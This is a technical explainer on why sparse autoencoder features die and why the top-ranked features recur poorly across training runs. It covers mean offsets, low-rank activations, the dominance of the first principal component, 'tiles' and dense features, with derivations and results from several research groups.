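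Suppose one of 4,096 coordinates equals 1,000 at every token and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Then ‖μ‖ = 1,000, ‖σ‖ ≈ 64 and γ ≈ 15.6. A typical entry of a random unit vector with 4,096 entries is about 1/64 in magnitude. A feature with a weight of +1/64 on the outlier has a shift of about +16, while its signal has a standard deviation of 1, so its pre-activation is positive at every token. With a weight of −1/64, the shift is about −16, and no realistic token brings the pre-activation above zero. Only features whose weight on the outlier is below about 0.004 in magnitude have pre-activations that are positive at some tokens and negative at others.

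If a feature's pre-activation is always negative, ReLU always sets it to zero, and Simon and colleagues call the feature dead-by-ReLU. A feature can also be dead-by-TopK, which means it passes ReLU but its pre-activation is never among the k largest. In this example, the dictionary has 8,192 features and k is 64. The 64 largest shifts are all above about 38, so a feature with a shift of +5 passes ReLU at every token but never ranks in the top 64.

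### Deriving the death rates

The entries of a random unit vector behave like independent normal variables with variance 1/d. Across features, the shift w·μ is therefore approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation ‖μ‖/√d. By the same reasoning, the signal has a typical standard deviation of ‖σ‖/√d. The derivation assumes that each feature's signal is normally distributed over tokens and that all features have roughly this standard deviation. Some real models violate one or both assumptions.

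A feature with a negative shift survives ReLU if its signal outweighs the shift on at least one of N tokens. The largest of N normal draws lies about C standard deviations above the mean, where C is the level that one draw in N is expected to exceed:

C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z. Simon and colleagues evaluate features on N = 100,000 tokens, which gives C = 4.26. The exact number of tokens matters little, since C rises only from 3.72 at 10,000 tokens to 4.75 at a million.

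A feature is thus dead-by-ReLU if w·μ < −C‖σ‖/√d. Dividing both sides by ‖μ‖/√d turns the left side into a standard normal number and the right side into −C/γ. The death rate is

P(dead-by-ReLU) = Φ(−C/γ).

Under TopK, a feature must reach the k-th highest score at some token. At high γ the shifts differ so much between features that the signals barely change their order, which makes the score needed for a place nearly the same at every token. It is the shift that only k of the n features exceed, or t_k‖μ‖/√d, where

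t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n).

A feature dies if its shift plus its largest signal stays below this level, that is, if w·μ < t_k‖μ‖/√d − C‖σ‖/√d. Dividing by ‖μ‖/√d again gives

P(dead-by-TopK) = Φ(t_k − C/γ).

This rate includes the features that ReLU always sets to zero, because a feature whose pre-activation is never positive cannot be among the top k either. Setting t_k = 0 gives the formula for ReLU.

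For k = 64 and n = 8,192, t_k = 2.42. At γ = 15, C/γ = 0.284, so with ReLU alone, Φ(−0.284) ≈ 39% of features are dead. By symmetry, another 39% have positive pre-activations at every token, and the sign depends on the input for the remaining 22%. With TopK, Φ(2.42 − 0.284) ≈ 98% of features are dead. About 135 of the 8,192 features can ever be active, and 64 of those are active at each token.

| γ | Dead-by-ReLU | Dead under TopK (k = 64, n = 8,192) |
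|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.01% | 3% |
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| 40 | 46% | 99% |
| limit for very large γ | 50% | 99.2% |

The TopK formula is accurate only above γ ≈ 3, because at lower values the signals reorder the features. Even so, TopK is much more sensitive to a mean offset than ReLU is.

The number of coordinates d cancels out of both formulas, and μ enters only through its length. At initialization, the number of dead features therefore doesn't depend on how the offset is distributed across coordinates. One coordinate with a mean of 1,000 kills as many features as ten coordinates each with a mean of 316.

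A few massive activations can inflate ‖σ‖ and make the measured γ smaller than it is for ordinary tokens. Yet an activation's length doesn't affect which features have the largest pre-activations when biases are zero, since making the activation ten times as long multiplies all its pre-activations by ten. Simon and colleagues therefore normalize each token's activation before computing γ, although they train the autoencoders on the original activations. Normalization raises γ by a median factor of 2.5 across the layers of GPT-2 and 5.3 across those of DINOv3-7B, a vision model. Without normalization, the DINOv3-7B layers with higher γ tended to have fewer dead features (a correlation of −0.61).

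### How well γ predicts death in real models

On synthetic data with one outlier coordinate of adjustable size, the share of dead features always rose with γ, and the ReLU deaths closely followed the formula. Changing the spread σ while keeping μ fixed produced the same curves, which confirms that the ratio between μ and σ matters, rather than either one alone.

Simon and colleagues then measured feature death at initialization in 454 model-layer combinations from 19 language, vision, protein and genomic models. The Spearman correlation between γ and the death rate, which compares only the rankings of the layers, was 0.82 for ReLU and 0.89 for TopK. They fitted no parameters to these data. The ReLU rates also mostly lie near the predicted curve, which matters because a formula that is wrong by a constant factor could still give a high rank correlation.

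The formula's predictions are off mainly because it assumes Gaussian activations. In some middle layers of ESM3, a protein model, activations have heavier tails than a normal distribution. The largest signal among 100,000 tokens in layer 29 is typically 8 standard deviations, compared with 4.26 for a Gaussian. At γ = 10, using 8 in the formula lowers the predicted ReLU death rate from 34% to 21%. This drop is about the size of the observed error, since the affected layers in two protein models have 5–15% fewer dead-by-ReLU features than predicted.

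AlphaFold3 has a γ of about 15, and about 98% of its features are dead at initialization, as the formula predicts. GPT-2 has a γ below 1 at the layer used for the comparison.

The evidence so far suggests that dead features caused by a large mean offset are a minor problem in language models. Simon and colleagues trained autoencoders on one middle layer of each model in their main suite, at several learning rates. For every language model, at least one learning rate produced a dictionary with no dead features. For many protein and vision models, most features stayed dead even at the best learning rate. Measuring γ is still worthwhile when training an autoencoder on a language model, but there is no reason to expect the death rates seen in AlphaFold3.

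That conclusion rests on small models. Only 87 of the 454 combinations come from language models: GPT-2, two Pythia models and two versions of ModernBERT, a text encoder. The largest of these has about 410 million parameters. Cao and colleagues saw the mean offset grow during the training of their Qwen3 model, so larger or longer-trained models could have a higher γ. Features can also be dead at initialization in language models, as 33% were at layer 11 of GPT-2 and 68% at layer 5 of ModernBERT. A good result at a middle layer after training therefore does not mean that every feature started out alive.

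### Why training repairs the damage slowly

Training can in principle undo the shift. The encoder subtracts the bias b_dec from each activation, so the shift becomes w·(μ − b_dec), which is zero when b_dec equals μ. Gradient descent moves b_dec toward μ because this reduces the reconstruction error, but reaching μ can take longer than any practical training run.

Simon and colleagues tracked the bias during training on synthetic activations with 50 coordinates, using a dictionary of 100 features, of which five could be active at once. When γ was 5 or less, the bias reached about 99% of μ within 200,000 steps. When γ was about 20, it reached only about 90% after 2 million steps, or about 8 billion training examples. When γ was 30 or more, it reached only 50–70% in the same number of steps, and 75–90% of features were still dead.

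A dead feature receives no gradient, so its own weights stay where they are. It can revive only if other parameters change, and which ones matter depends on how it died:

- **Dead-by-TopK features** revive when the winning features become weaker. The winners have large positive shifts and quickly learn to reconstruct μ. After that their scores fall, and other features can enter the top k. At γ = 20 this took about 200,000 steps, even when Simon and colleagues held the bias fixed.
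- **Dead-by-ReLU features** need the bias to move. With the bias fixed, none of those that began with only negative pre-activations revived. With a trainable bias, their number declined slowly and had not reached zero after 2 million steps.

The bias learns slowly partly because of how gradients scale. A change in an encoder weight is multiplied by the input, so a tiny change has a large effect when μ is long, but a change in the bias is not multiplied. The effect remains under SignSGD, an optimizer that moves every parameter by the same amount at each step. At γ = 20, features captured the mean within a few thousand steps, regardless of its length. The bias covered about 60% of a mean of length 10 after a million steps and barely moved toward a mean of length 200.

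Training the features alongside the bias slows the bias further, because once the features reconstruct μ, little error remains to move the bias toward it. With all features frozen at γ = 20, the bias reached 99% of μ in about 120,000 steps, but when the features were also trained, it reached only 87% after a million steps.

Recovery therefore depends on the absolute length of μ, while the initial death rate depends only on γ. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15 and start with about 98% of features dead. But the length of μ is about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and only 500 in ESM3. After the same amount of training, 98% of features are still dead in AlphaFold3, compared with 83% in ESM3.

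Whether the mean offset lies on one coordinate or is spread over many doesn't matter at initialization, but it probably affects recovery. Adam changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate per step, or 0.001 at the highest rate Simon and colleagues tried. If a mean offset of 80,000 lay on one coordinate, the bias would need about 80 million steps to reach it. If an offset of the same size were spread evenly over AlphaFold3's 384 coordinates, each entry would be about 4,100 and the bias would need about 4 million steps. This rough estimate ignores competition from the features, but it suggests that an outlier on a single coordinate is especially hard for the bias to learn.

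### Why AuxK helps only at moderate γ

AuxK is an auxiliary loss that trains dead features to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. It applies ReLU to the dead features first, so a feature whose pre-activation is always negative still gets no gradient. Simon and colleagues compared runs with and without AuxK at five values of γ, and the bias approached μ at almost the same rate in both.

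AuxK instead prevents new deaths during training. When features in the top k weaken and free up places, the same downward movement pushes some other features below zero, making them dead-by-ReLU. Simon and colleagues call this collateral death. It offsets about 4% of the TopK revivals at γ = 2, half at γ = 20 and nearly all at γ = 30, where dead-by-TopK features fall by 32 percentage points and dead-by-ReLU features rise by 31. At γ = 30, the total number of dead features therefore barely changes, even though many features change state.

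With AuxK, features that pass ReLU but fall outside the top k receive a gradient, which helps keep them above zero. Collateral death stays near zero up to γ ≈ 20, but at γ = 30 it is as common as without AuxK because the scores fall too steeply. At γ = 30, most dead-by-ReLU features have also been dead from the start, and AuxK cannot revive them.

Results on real activations fit this account. In layer 24 of ESM3, where γ is about 8, about 75% of features were dead after ordinary training and about 25% after training with AuxK. In the worst models of the main suite, at least 75% of features were dead even with AuxK.

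How far AuxK can help appears to depend on dictionary size, learning rate and training length, so a fixed cutoff in γ would be misleading. In one synthetic experiment at γ = 40, AuxK took about 800,000 steps to reduce dead features to nearly the level achieved by subtracting the mean. In another at the same γ, more than 84% of the 8,192 features stayed dead with AuxK at all but the highest learning rate.

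### Low-rank activations kill features too

Subtracting the mean before training prevents nearly all the deaths caused by the offset, but many features are still dead in Evo1, a model of DNA sequences. Subtraction lowers the share of Evo1's features that are dead at initialization from 96% to 73%, and about 58% are still dead after training. ReLU causes none of the deaths that remain at initialization. These features have positive pre-activations at some tokens, but they are never among the k largest, which are the only ones TopK keeps.

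The cause is that Evo1's activations are low-rank, with four of 4,096 principal components holding 99% of the variance. A feature's signal has variance wᵀΣw, where w is the feature's weight vector and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, so features that line up with those four components have much larger signals than the rest. This breaks the assumption that all features have about the same signal size.

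Many features can be dead even when the mean is zero. Suppose, as an extreme case, that all activations lie on one line through the mean, so that x − μ = a·v, where v is a fixed direction and a is a number that depends on the token. After centering, each feature's score is a(w·v), where w is its encoder vector. The same k features have the highest scores whenever a is positive, and another k do whenever a is negative. At most 2k features can therefore activate. For k = 64, that is 128 out of 8,192, so more than 98% are dead.

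Evo1 has a few directions instead of one, so more features survive, but the competition works similarly. A feature with a weaker signal often follows the same pattern as a stronger one, peaks at the same tokens, and loses to it there. In Evo1, the median signal variance of live features is 2.9 times that of dead ones. When Simon and colleagues gradually made the variances of the principal components more equal, the number of dead features fell steadily to zero, as it does under full whitening. This is good evidence that the uneven variance causes features to die.

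Simon and colleagues summarize the spread of variance by the effective rank, exp(−Σ p_j log p_j), where p_j is the share of variance along principal component j. If m directions share the variance equally and the others have none, the effective rank is m. The effective rank is about 3 in Evo1, or 0.07% of d. In four protein and vision models, it is below 1.5% of d in the first layer, where 21–26% of features remain dead after centering. In the language models, even the layers that Simon and colleagues list as worst after centering have effective ranks of 20–46% of d and no dead features at initialization.

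Language models do have low-rank activations in the outputs of attention blocks, before these are added to the residual stream. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) found an effective rank of about 60% of d there, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. These percentages are not comparable with those of Simon and colleagues, because Wang and colleagues compute each component's share from standard deviations instead of variances, which gives a higher effective rank for the same data. They also left out activations with extreme norms, which is why the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B can appear nearly full-rank in their results even though PC1 holds 97% of its variance when the first token is included.

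The low rank of attention outputs comes largely from the matrix that combines the heads, which shrinks some directions much more than others. In publicly released autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, the number of dead features closely tracked the effective rank of the activations. There were many dead features for attention outputs at every layer and for MLP outputs in the last two layers, but not for the residual stream. This supports the view that ordinary language models are not badly affected in the residual stream, where most people train autoencoders.

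Wang and colleagues removed nearly all the dead features in attention-output dictionaries by initializing the feature directions in the subspace with the most variance and training with SparseAdam, a version of Adam that leaves a parameter and its running averages unchanged while its gradient is zero. In a dictionary of a million features, this reduced the share of dead features from 87% to below 1%. They leave open whether features die because of competition with other features or because of the optimizer. The Evo1 result shows that competition alone can kill features when the rank is extremely low. The optimizer also appears to contribute in the largest attention-output dictionaries, where many features stayed dead with the better initialization until SparseAdam was added.

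In larger language models, part of a residual-stream dictionary may still go unused after the mean is subtracted. Delisle and Tan subtract the mean before training and count a feature as alive if it activates on at least about one token in 1,000. They found that 96% of features were alive in GPT-2, 60% in Llama-3.1-8B and only 36% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Removing PC1 as well raised the figure to 73% for Llama and 53% for Qwen, which suggests that one dominant direction reduces the number of live features, much as a few directions do in Evo1. Features below the threshold are not necessarily dead, since a feature for a rare word could activate less often and still be useful.

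## Features and scores dominated by one direction

A dominant PC1 also makes a reconstruction look more accurate than it is outside PC1, and it fills the list of a dictionary's most important features with ones that another training run would not find. The main evidence comes from Delisle and Tan, who trained TopK autoencoders with k = 64 on a middle layer of ten language models: GPT-2, four Pythia models, Qwen-2.5-7B, two sizes of Llama-3.1 and two of Gemma-2. They repeated the training with different random seeds, usually five per model. Their paper is a recent preprint, so its measurements deserve more caution than its algebra, which anyone can check.

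### Content error behind a good score

Let e = x − x̂ be the reconstruction error at one token. Its component along PC1 is perpendicular to the rest of it, so the squared lengths add up: ‖e‖² = ‖e_PC1‖² + ‖e_rest‖². The total variance V splits in the same way, into w1·V along PC1 and (1 − w1)·V of content variance. Dividing the average squared error by V gives

FVU = w1·FVU_PC1 + (1 − w1)·FVU_content,

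where FVU_PC1 is the unexplained fraction of the variance along PC1, and FVU_content is the unexplained fraction of the content variance. In Delisle and Tan's dictionaries, less than 0.3% of the total error lies along PC1. Dropping the PC1 term leaves

FVU_content ≈ FVU/(1 − w1).

In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 accounts for 99.888% of the variance and content accounts for the other 0.112%. The dictionary fails to explain 33% of the content variance, but this is only 0.037% of the total variance. The usual score for variance explained is therefore 99.96%, which understates the content error by a factor of about 890.

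| Model | w1 | FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 892 |
| GPT-2 | 96.85% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.74% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.21% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 26 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.29% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

FVU and content FVU can rank two models in opposite order. Of the nine models with these measurements, Qwen has the lowest FVU and the highest content FVU. By FVU, its dictionary is 180 times as accurate as the one for Gemma-2-9B, but it leaves a larger fraction of the content variance unexplained.

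For a given model, layer and set of tokens, w1 is fixed, so FVU still ranks two dictionaries correctly on the same data if both reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly. That condition is strict in Qwen, where missing 0.1% of the variance along PC1 would nearly quadruple the FVU. For publicly released dictionaries, FVU understates content error by anywhere from a few percent to a factor of about 220, depending largely on how their makers normalized or filtered the activations.

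Despite its content FVU of 33%, the autoencoder reconstructed content better than principal component analysis when Delisle and Tan compared them, allowing 64 coefficients outside PC1. For Qwen, the next 64 principal components left 59% of the content variance unexplained, and choosing the best 64 components separately for each token left 47%. The autoencoder left 32% on the same data.

The name "content" also seems fair for the part of the activation outside PC1. In eight models, that part explained more than 91% of the variation in how frequent the current token is, while the PC1 coefficient explained at most 1.4%.

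Judged by FVU alone, an autoencoder can look much worse on a model without outliers. In DINOv2-base, PC1 holds 96% of the variance at image patches, and an autoencoder has an FVU of 0.013 and a content FVU of 0.34. Another version of DINOv2 has registers, which are extra tokens that take over the role of the patches with very large activations. In that version, PC1 holds only 4% of the variance, and the autoencoder's FVU is 33 times higher, at 0.43, close to its content FVU of 0.44.

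### Many ways to rebuild one direction

An autoencoder can reconstruct PC1 accurately and still represent it differently in every training run. Suppose the activation is x = 100v, where v is the unit vector along PC1, and all biases are zero. A single feature that points along v reconstructs x with a score of 100. Two features can do it just as well:

d₁ = cos θ·v + sin θ·u and d₂ = cos θ·v − sin θ·u,

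where u is any unit vector perpendicular to v. If both features have the same score, their components along u cancel.

The squared alignment of each feature with PC1 is cos²θ. At a squared alignment of 0.1, cos θ = 0.316 and sin θ = 0.949, so each feature needs a score of 100/(2 × 0.316) = 158. Each then contributes 50 along v, and their contributions of 150 and −150 along u cancel, so the sum is exactly 100v.

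TopK training does not favor the single aligned feature in this example, because both solutions have zero error and use fewer than 64 features, and the loss does not depend on the size of the scores. Every other choice of θ and u also gives zero error with fewer than 64 features, so infinitely many dictionaries are equally good. If another run learns a direction u′ perpendicular to u, its two features have a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with d₁ and d₂. Delisle and Tan use the term "tiles" for partly aligned features that together rebuild PC1.

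An L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the scores, favors the aligned feature, because its score is 100 while the two tiles' scores total 316. In general, when features of length one reconstruct x exactly, their scores sum to at least ‖x‖, and they reach this minimum only if every active feature points along x. Adding more tiles with a squared alignment of 0.1 doesn't reduce the penalty, because their scores still total 316.

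Tiles also distort ablation, the usual test of a feature's importance. Ablation sets the feature's score to zero and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. The table shows the squared reconstruction error in the example.

| Features | Sum of scores | Removed | Error along PC1 | Error outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One aligned feature | 100 | the feature | 10,000 | 0 |
| Two tiles | 316 | one tile | 2,500 | 22,500 |
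| Two tiles | 316 | both tiles | 10,000 | 0 |

Removing one tile does 2.5 times as much damage as removing both. Most of the error comes from the remaining tile's component along u, which the removed tile had cancelled. Ablating one tile therefore adds a large vector to the residual stream that the original activation did not contain, so the ablation overstates how much the model relies on what that tile represents.

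A real dictionary splits the vector among more tiles, so removing one leaves a smaller error outside PC1. In GPT-2, tokens with very large activations have a norm above about 750, and at these tokens about 63 of the autoencoder's 64 active features have a squared alignment with PC1 of at least 0.01. If 63 tiles with a squared alignment of 0.1 shared a vector of length 750 equally, removing one would leave an error of about 36 outside PC1. The dictionary's typical error outside PC1 at these tokens is about 16, so by this rough estimate, ablating a single tile more than doubles it.

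Delisle and Tan tested the explanation by removing only part of each feature's contribution. Ablating each of GPT-2's 50 most important features separately gives increases in loss that add up to 4.83. Removing only the components outside PC1, which leaves the reconstruction of PC1 intact, gives a total of 4.71, while removing only the components along PC1 gives 0.06. That result alone is weak evidence for tiles, because an ordinary feature also lies mostly outside PC1. The two Gemma-2 models show the same pattern, even though few of their top features are tiles.

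Measuring the cancellation directly gives better evidence. For a group of features, this measure is the sum of the squared lengths of their separate contributions outside PC1, divided by the squared length of their combined contribution outside PC1. Random groups gave ratios of 0.89–0.99, which means almost no cancellation. Groups of PC1-aligned features gave ratios from 1.9 in Gemma-2-9B to 457 in Qwen.

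The results of joint ablation in Qwen also match the example. When Delisle and Tan removed the top 50 features one at a time, the features' components outside PC1 accounted for 92% of the damage. When they removed all 50 together, the loss rose by 5.7. Removing only the components along PC1 raised the loss by 4.4, compared with 2.0 for the components outside PC1.

### The most important features recur least

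A feature counts as shared if its cosine similarity with some feature in another run is at least 0.7. By this rule, 47% of all living features in GPT-2's dictionary are shared, but only 5.5% of the 50 most important ones are. One would expect important features to be shared more often, since the model and its data should determine an important direction more strongly than a minor one.

| Model | All living features | Top 10 | Top 50 | Top 150 | Top 300 |
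|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 47% | 10% | 5.5% | 46% | 60% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 48% | 10% | 6% | 39% | 62% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 63% | 20% | 6% | 53% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 68% | 40% | 63% | 73% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58% | 98% | 92% | 90% | 84% |

The inversion affects only the top of the ranking. By the 300th feature, sharing is above the dictionary-wide rate in every row. Over the whole dictionary, importance and reproducibility have a weak positive rank correlation, between 0.11 and 0.19 in every model. But researchers often select features from the top of such rankings, for example to trace how a model carries out a task.

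The number of affected features fits the tile explanation. Each dictionary has 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of its live features. Tiles have a squared alignment of at least 0.01 or 0.03, depending on the model, and at most 2.6% of them recur in another run. Less aligned features recur at the normal rate. Features with an alignment of at least 0.6 recur in every run, but five of the ten dictionaries have no such features. Tiles' share of the total ablation importance is also 2 to 66 times their share of features, with the lowest ratios in the Gemma models.

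The number of tiles seems to depend more on k than on dictionary size. In GPT-2, doubling the dictionary left the median at 64 tiles, but halving k to 32 reduced it to 35. Doubling k to 128 raised it only slightly, to about 70. This suggests that tiles fill most of the active slots available at tokens with massive activations, up to some limit.

Tiles are also hard to interpret. Delisle and Tan had one language model describe each feature from examples and a second model use the description to predict where the feature would be active. Guessing would score 0.5. For Pythia-1.4B, the 100 most important features scored 0.55 and 100 random ones scored 0.77. When the two models swapped roles, the top features scored 0.67 and the random ones 0.73. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, where tiles play a smaller part in the ranking, the top features were about as easy to describe as random ones.

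Removing PC1 gives the most direct evidence that this one direction causes most of the inversion. When Delisle and Tan trained the autoencoders on activations with PC1 removed, top-50 sharing rose to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models. Excluding PC1-aligned features from the ranking, without retraining, worked about as well. In Pythia-160M, removing PC1 raised sharing from 4% to 86%, and removing up to 49 more components did not consistently improve it further.

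### What a penalty on the scores changes

If tiles persist because TopK does not penalize the size of the scores, adding a small penalty should make the top features more reproducible. Delisle and Tan added such a penalty, β·Σz_j, to the TopK loss for GPT-2, where z_j is the score of feature j. Top-50 sharing rose from 6.4% without the penalty to 15% at β = 0.03, 52% at β = 0.1 and 94.9% at β = 0.3. The average number of active features and the content FVU changed by less than 1%.

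The details don't fit the simple example so well, because a few aligned features did not replace the tiles at β = 0.3. The number of features with an alignment between 0.01 and 0.3 instead rose from 65 to about 1,300 per run, and they still made up 73% of the top 50. However, 72% of them now recurred in other runs, up from 3%, and their components outside PC1 had also become similar between runs. The penalty apparently gives one solution a lower total loss than the many others that are equally accurate, but in a real dictionary that solution is not a single feature along PC1.

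Initializing one feature along PC1 and then training normally is closer to what the two-feature example suggests. In GPT-2, this reduced the median number of tiles from 65 to one and raised top-50 sharing from 5.5% to 68%. However, content FVU rose from 0.149 to 0.165, and the number of living features fell from about 2,860 to 2,110. The aligned solution therefore involves a tradeoff, and tiling may help training in some way that the example leaves out.

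A comparison of five training objectives supports the same explanation. They differ in how they limit the number of active features:

- **BatchTopK** keeps the largest scores across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active features than others.
- **JumpReLU** sets a score to zero unless it exceeds a threshold for that feature. In this comparison, the thresholds followed a schedule.
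- **Gated** autoencoders decide separately whether a feature is active and how large its score is, and penalize only the part that makes the first decision.
- **ReLU + L1** penalizes the scores themselves.

The table shows the percentage of the top 50 features that recur in another run. For comparison, the last column gives the percentage for the whole TopK dictionary.

| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU + L1 | Whole TopK dictionary |
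|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6 | 33 | 32 | 47 | 97 | 46 |
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 11 | 100 | 47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | 62 | 61 | 99 | 97 | 66 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10 | 14 | 12 | 86 | 98.5 | 63 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 80.5 | 72.5 | 76 | 79 | 97 | 58 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90 | 90 | 75 | 63 | 95 | 58 |

The TopK figures for some models differ from those given earlier because this comparison ranks only the 1,500 features with the largest average squared scores. ReLU + L1 is the only objective that avoids the inversion in every model tested, and the only one that always penalizes the scores used in the reconstruction.

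The Gated results are less regular. In Pythia-6.9B, a slightly stronger gate penalty raised sharing from 15% to 77%. A follow-up on GPT-2 is easier to interpret, and it found that in that model the penalty has to act on the size of the scores to have an effect. A small extra penalty raised top-50 sharing from 11% to 89% when it acted only on the parameters that set the size of a score, but sharing stayed at 10% when the same penalty acted only on the encoder weights that also control whether a feature is active.

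Replacing TopK with ReLU + L1 can reduce reconstruction quality, though. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on GPT-2 with about 62 to 64 active features per token. Only 0.3% of the ReLU + L1 features almost never recurred, versus 9.8% for TopK, but the ReLU + L1 dictionary explained 83% of the variance instead of 89%. L1 shrinks every score, including those of features that reconstruct the activation correctly.

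Adding a weak penalty to TopK seems to avoid most of this drawback, but the penalty can be too strong. In a separate set of GPT-2 runs that also limited the size of each gradient step, a penalty strength of β = 0.3 left almost no features active, and the dictionary explained none of the content variance.

### Where the inversion stops

Neither Gemma-2 model shows the inversion when features are ranked by ablation. Their top-50 sharing is 87% and 92%, well above the dictionary-wide 58%. They also have the lowest values of w1, which supports the link with PC1. Across the ten models, the correlation between w1 and top-50 sharing is −0.93, but much of it comes from the gap between the Gemma models and the rest. GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, for example, both have a w1 of about 0.97, but their top-50 sharing is 5.5% and 40%.

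The choice of importance measure matters more for Gemma than these figures suggest. A common shortcut is to estimate a feature's importance by multiplying its score by the gradient of the loss with respect to that score. Under this measure, top-50 sharing falls to 46% in Gemma-2-2B and 16% in Gemma-2-9B, below the rate for their whole dictionaries. Removing PC1 raises sharing only to 63% and 47%, so other causes probably contribute to the low rates.

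Llama's weaker inversion is related to position, since its tiles are active almost only at the start-of-text marker. They account for less of the total ablation importance than the tiles in Qwen or GPT-2 do. Only 3% of them recur in another run, so they are no more reproducible than tiles elsewhere.

The first token also explains most of the inversion in GPT-2. When Delisle and Tan re-ranked the features of the same dictionaries without the loss at the first position, top-50 sharing rose from 5.5% to 70%. First positions make up only about 1.3% of the tokens in their data, yet they had largely determined which features looked important.

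This remedy works only when the massive activations are confined to the first position. It doesn't work for Qwen, or for Llama when the tokenizer doesn't add a beginning-of-sequence token. Without that token, Llama's first principal component still explains 91% of the variance at positions after the first.

Part of the problem comes from setting scores to zero. Replacing each active score with a randomly drawn active score of the same feature instead raises top-50 sharing from 5.5% to 83% in GPT-2, but only to 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B. The change in GPT-2 is probably large because its massive activations are nearly constant, so each tile has about the same score whenever it helps rebuild them. Swapping one active score for another then barely disturbs the cancellation.

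The effect varies between layers of the same model. In Pythia-1.4B, top-50 sharing is 14% at layer 3 and 8% at layer 12, where PC1 dominates. Sharing is 96% without correction at the final layer, where PC1 does not dominate.

All of these dictionaries are fairly small and were trained on five million tokens of Wikipedia text in pieces of at most 128 tokens. The inversion could be weaker in dictionaries trained on long documents, because longer pieces lower w1 in models whose massive activations occur mainly at the first token.

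### Dense features along PC1

Some features that represent PC1 do recur, and Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that features of this kind reflect real structure in the model. They studied dense features, which they define as features active on more than 10% of tokens. Their main examples come from Gemma Scope, a public set of JumpReLU autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B. Sparse autoencoders are supposed to explain each token with a few specific features, so some researchers have tried to remove dense features with extra penalties.

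Many dense features come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this by comparing each feature with every other feature. For each pair, they multiplied the cosine similarity of the encoder vectors by that of the decoder vectors, and they kept each feature's highest product as its score. Two negative similarities give a positive product, so an exactly opposite pair scores 1. Most features active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The same trend appeared in TopK autoencoders and in GPT-2.

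Pairs of opposing features arise because scores can't be negative. After centering, an activation's coefficient along PC1 is positive at some tokens and negative at others. A feature pointing along PC1 can only increase that coefficient, so the dictionary needs another feature pointing the opposite way to reduce it. At each layer, one pair reconstructs most of PC1, with a cosine similarity above 0.75. Delisle and Tan's dictionary for Gemma-2-2B has exactly two features with a squared alignment of at least 0.6, which may be such a pair.

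Dense features and tiles can both represent PC1, but they are different. A dense pair has one feature for each sign of PC1 and is active on much of the text. GPT-2's tiles are partly aligned with PC1 and concentrated on rare tokens with massive activations. About three PC1-aligned features are active on average at ordinary tokens, compared with 63 at these rare tokens. The difference is less clear in Qwen, where about 27 are active at ordinary tokens.

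The main evidence that dense features come from the activations, and not from chance events in training, is a retraining experiment. Sun and colleagues (2025) found the subspace spanned by the dense features at layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, deleted it from the activations and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. The new autoencoder learned almost no dense features. Deleting the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features did not have this effect. The results were similar for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features.

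The strongest evidence that dense features have a function comes from directions other than PC1. Some of these features track how far a token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and others promote next tokens that begin with a particular letter. One pair of features tracks the model's uncertainty about the next token. Removing the pair's direction changes that uncertainty, and the effect shrinks when the scale factor of the final RMSNorm is held fixed. This suggests that the model uses the direction to adjust its confidence through normalization.

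Sun and colleagues (2025) report that the pair of features along PC1 is generally hard to interpret and fits none of their functional classes. They explain fewer than half of all dense features and acknowledge that some may be noisy mixtures of sparse ones. Their results for PC1 therefore don't establish what the paper's title claims.

Experiments on the models themselves do show that PC1 affects their predictions. Delisle and Tan replaced each activation's PC1 coefficient with its overall average, which raised GPT-2's loss from 3.93 to 4.73 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 2.60 to 4.61. Replacing it with the average for the same token position left both losses almost unchanged. Predictions in these two models therefore depend on PC1 being large at the right position, but very little on how it varies from text to text. In Qwen, where later tokens also carry massive activations, using the position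 average still raised the loss from 2.58 to 4.44.

A feature along PC1 can therefore reflect how the model works without carrying information about the text. Deleting it from a dictionary because it is dense would discard something the model's computation depends on, but its high importance score is no reason to look for a concept that it represents.

### Instability that has nothing to do with PC1

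Removing PC1 makes the top features reproducible but hardly changes how reproducible the rest of the dictionary is. Between 44% and 68% of all living features recur in another run, with or without PC1. A feature that differs between runs is therefore not necessarily a tile.

Gerasimov and colleagues studied this wider instability by training 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, varying only their starting weights. Each had 16,384 features and was trained on a billion tokens. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% recurred in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the instability but did not eliminate it, and about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

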